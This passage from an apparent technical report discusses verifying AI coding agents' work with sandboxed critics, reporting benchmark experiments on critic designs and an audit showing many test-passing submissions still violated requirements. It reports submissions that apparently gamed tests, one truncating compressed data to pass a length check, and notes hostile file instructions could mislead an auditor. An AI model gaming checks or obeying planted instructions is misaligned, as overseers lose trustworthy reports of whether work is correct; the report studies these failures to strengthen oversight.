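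Hostile instructions in a file could also mislead the auditor. The signed record would preserve evidence of the attack but would not stop the false approval. The experiment also only simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor's model ran on an outside company's servers. Such attestation could help prove that a review took place, but for an auditor that lacks test results, an ordinary independent runner is simpler and more useful.

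### Running code in a disposable copy

The harness can also give the auditor a fresh copy of the submitted commit, let it run any commands there, and delete the copy afterwards. The auditor can then try an input, look at the output and choose the next input accordingly, without having to describe each test to somebody else and wait for the result. The security and cost reasons for denying it a shell still apply.

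*WebAnything* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that rebuild websites as practice environments. The harness freezes the developer's version, and an auditor in a separate context opens and operates the pages, then compares the results with evidence from the original site. The auditor can't edit the code, and tests that change stored data restore that data afterwards. In one case, the auditor found that a text editor on a page was in the wrong place and looked wrong. The developer repaired it, the harness froze the new version, and the auditor repeated its checks, so the sign-off rests on the auditor's own observations of the repaired version.

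Zhang and colleagues ran the largest experiment with such auditors, using critics that could run checks but not edit the work. They compared 17 ways of organising verification, with seven models as the developer and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The developer checked its own work in 13 of the designs, and a critic reviewed it in the other four.

| Design | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost relative to no added verification |
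|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 times on Terminal-Bench, 0.93 to 0.94 on SWE-bench |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 and 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Self-checks at the end (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 and 1.48 to 1.56 if the harness rejects the work |
| Review by a critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 and 1.00 to 1.04 |

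The points are changes in the average share of tasks solved. The critics improved results most consistently, although the best self-check design did almost as well on SWE-bench Verified but cost much more. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model, even when it reviewed stronger developers. With about 30 tasks per benchmark, one task is worth about three points, so the differences between the four critic designs are not very meaningful.

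All four critics received the task and the developer's changes, and two also received the trajectory, the record of the developer's reasoning and actions. On Terminal-Bench, the critics with the trajectory produced larger gains (8.4 and 9.5 points) than those without it (5.9 and 6.9). On SWE-bench Verified, neither pair was clearly better, with gains of 6.1 and 3.9 points with the trajectory and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. In a third test, people compared finished visual work such as games and charts and preferred the results from critics without the trajectory. The trajectory also made the critic 29 to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default. An auditor that can't run code may need the trajectory more, because it contains the only test output the auditor can see.

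Further reviews helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, in a version where the critic saw only the changes:

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics cost less than four rounds because the developer received all their findings together and revised once. The averages include some large differences between developer models. A second round raised one model's score from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

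In the standard one-round design, the developer revised the work after an objection and the harness accepted the new version without another review, so the critic never signed off on it. The critic's findings may still have improved that version. An audit that follows the rules for a valid sign-off would need at least one more round, which might cause new disputes as well as catch new errors.

In one case, a critic that could run code found a bug the developer had missed. The task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that both versions wrote identical data files. The developer tried valid and invalid transactions and declared success. The critic set up a copy in a temporary folder and entered a purchase that cost more than the buyer had. The Python program wrote the negative balance with a minus sign, but the COBOL field had no room for one, so the file was 103 bytes long instead of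 102. The developer reproduced the difference and fixed the number format, and the program passed the benchmark's tests. The same model failed the task without a critic.

A careful reader might have predicted this fault from the COBOL field definition, but by running both programs, the critic got the exact difference in the files and an input that reproduced it, so the developer had little to dispute. A well-supported finding doesn't guarantee a repair, though. In another task, the critic showed that a program didn't finish its cleanup after a cancellation, but the developer reached the 45-minute limit before finishing a fix.

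All four critics could run code. Their instructions included the line "A clean read settles nothing" and allowed them to approve work only on the basis of checks they had run. The experiment suggests that running more code isn't enough by itself. In two of the self-check designs, the harness gave the developer the same instruction to run its own work before finishing. When the instruction came as a user message, the score rose 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and fell 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. When it came as a system message, the scores rose 4.5 and 1.5 points. A second reviewer therefore seems to matter, but these results don't show how well a reviewer without a shell would have done.

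The critics also worked in the developer's live sandbox rather than in a disposable copy. They had written instructions not to change the work and to put their own test files in a temporary folder, which the critic in the COBOL case followed. A separate copy would make these instructions unnecessary but would require setting up the project a second time.

### What a genuine pass leaves open

A test result can be genuine, independent and correctly recorded while the code is still wrong, because a test checks only the behaviour it exercises. Yao and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 4,487 submissions by recent models across five coding benchmarks. Each submission had passed the benchmark's own tests, so the result did not depend on the developer's claim. The full audit found that 1,545 of the submissions (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task.

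| Benchmark | Submissions that passed | Share that violated a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE supplied most of the submissions, and without it the overall share would be 18.6%. The high rate for DeepSWE is surprising because its creators wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weak tests that benchmarks often take from real projects. Its tasks are also long, so a test suite can miss more requirements.

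Some faults were ordinary oversights. One task asked for a way to assign values to every second item of a list, or to a list in reverse order. When a program assigned a list to itself in reverse, the submitted code overwrote values it still needed. The tests did not cover this case because they always took the new values from a separate list.

Other submissions seem to have exploited the tests. In one task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than an earlier one, and the test compared only their lengths. If the compressed data was not smaller, the submission truncated it to one byte less than the earlier snapshot's length. The truncated file passed the test but no longer held valid compressed data. An auditor could find this by reading the diff, and could then ask the runner to decompress a snapshot.

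The 34.4% figure depends on language models' judgement of what each task required, although every rejected submission also failed a test that the reference solution passed. Yao and colleagues did not count a submission as wrong if the task was unclear on the point. For example, one task required a program to write its results to a file named in a setting, but didn't mention file names that contain a colon. The reference solution handled these names, while many submissions did not. More test runs would only confirm that the programs differ, so the person who wrote the task has to decide whether such names should work.
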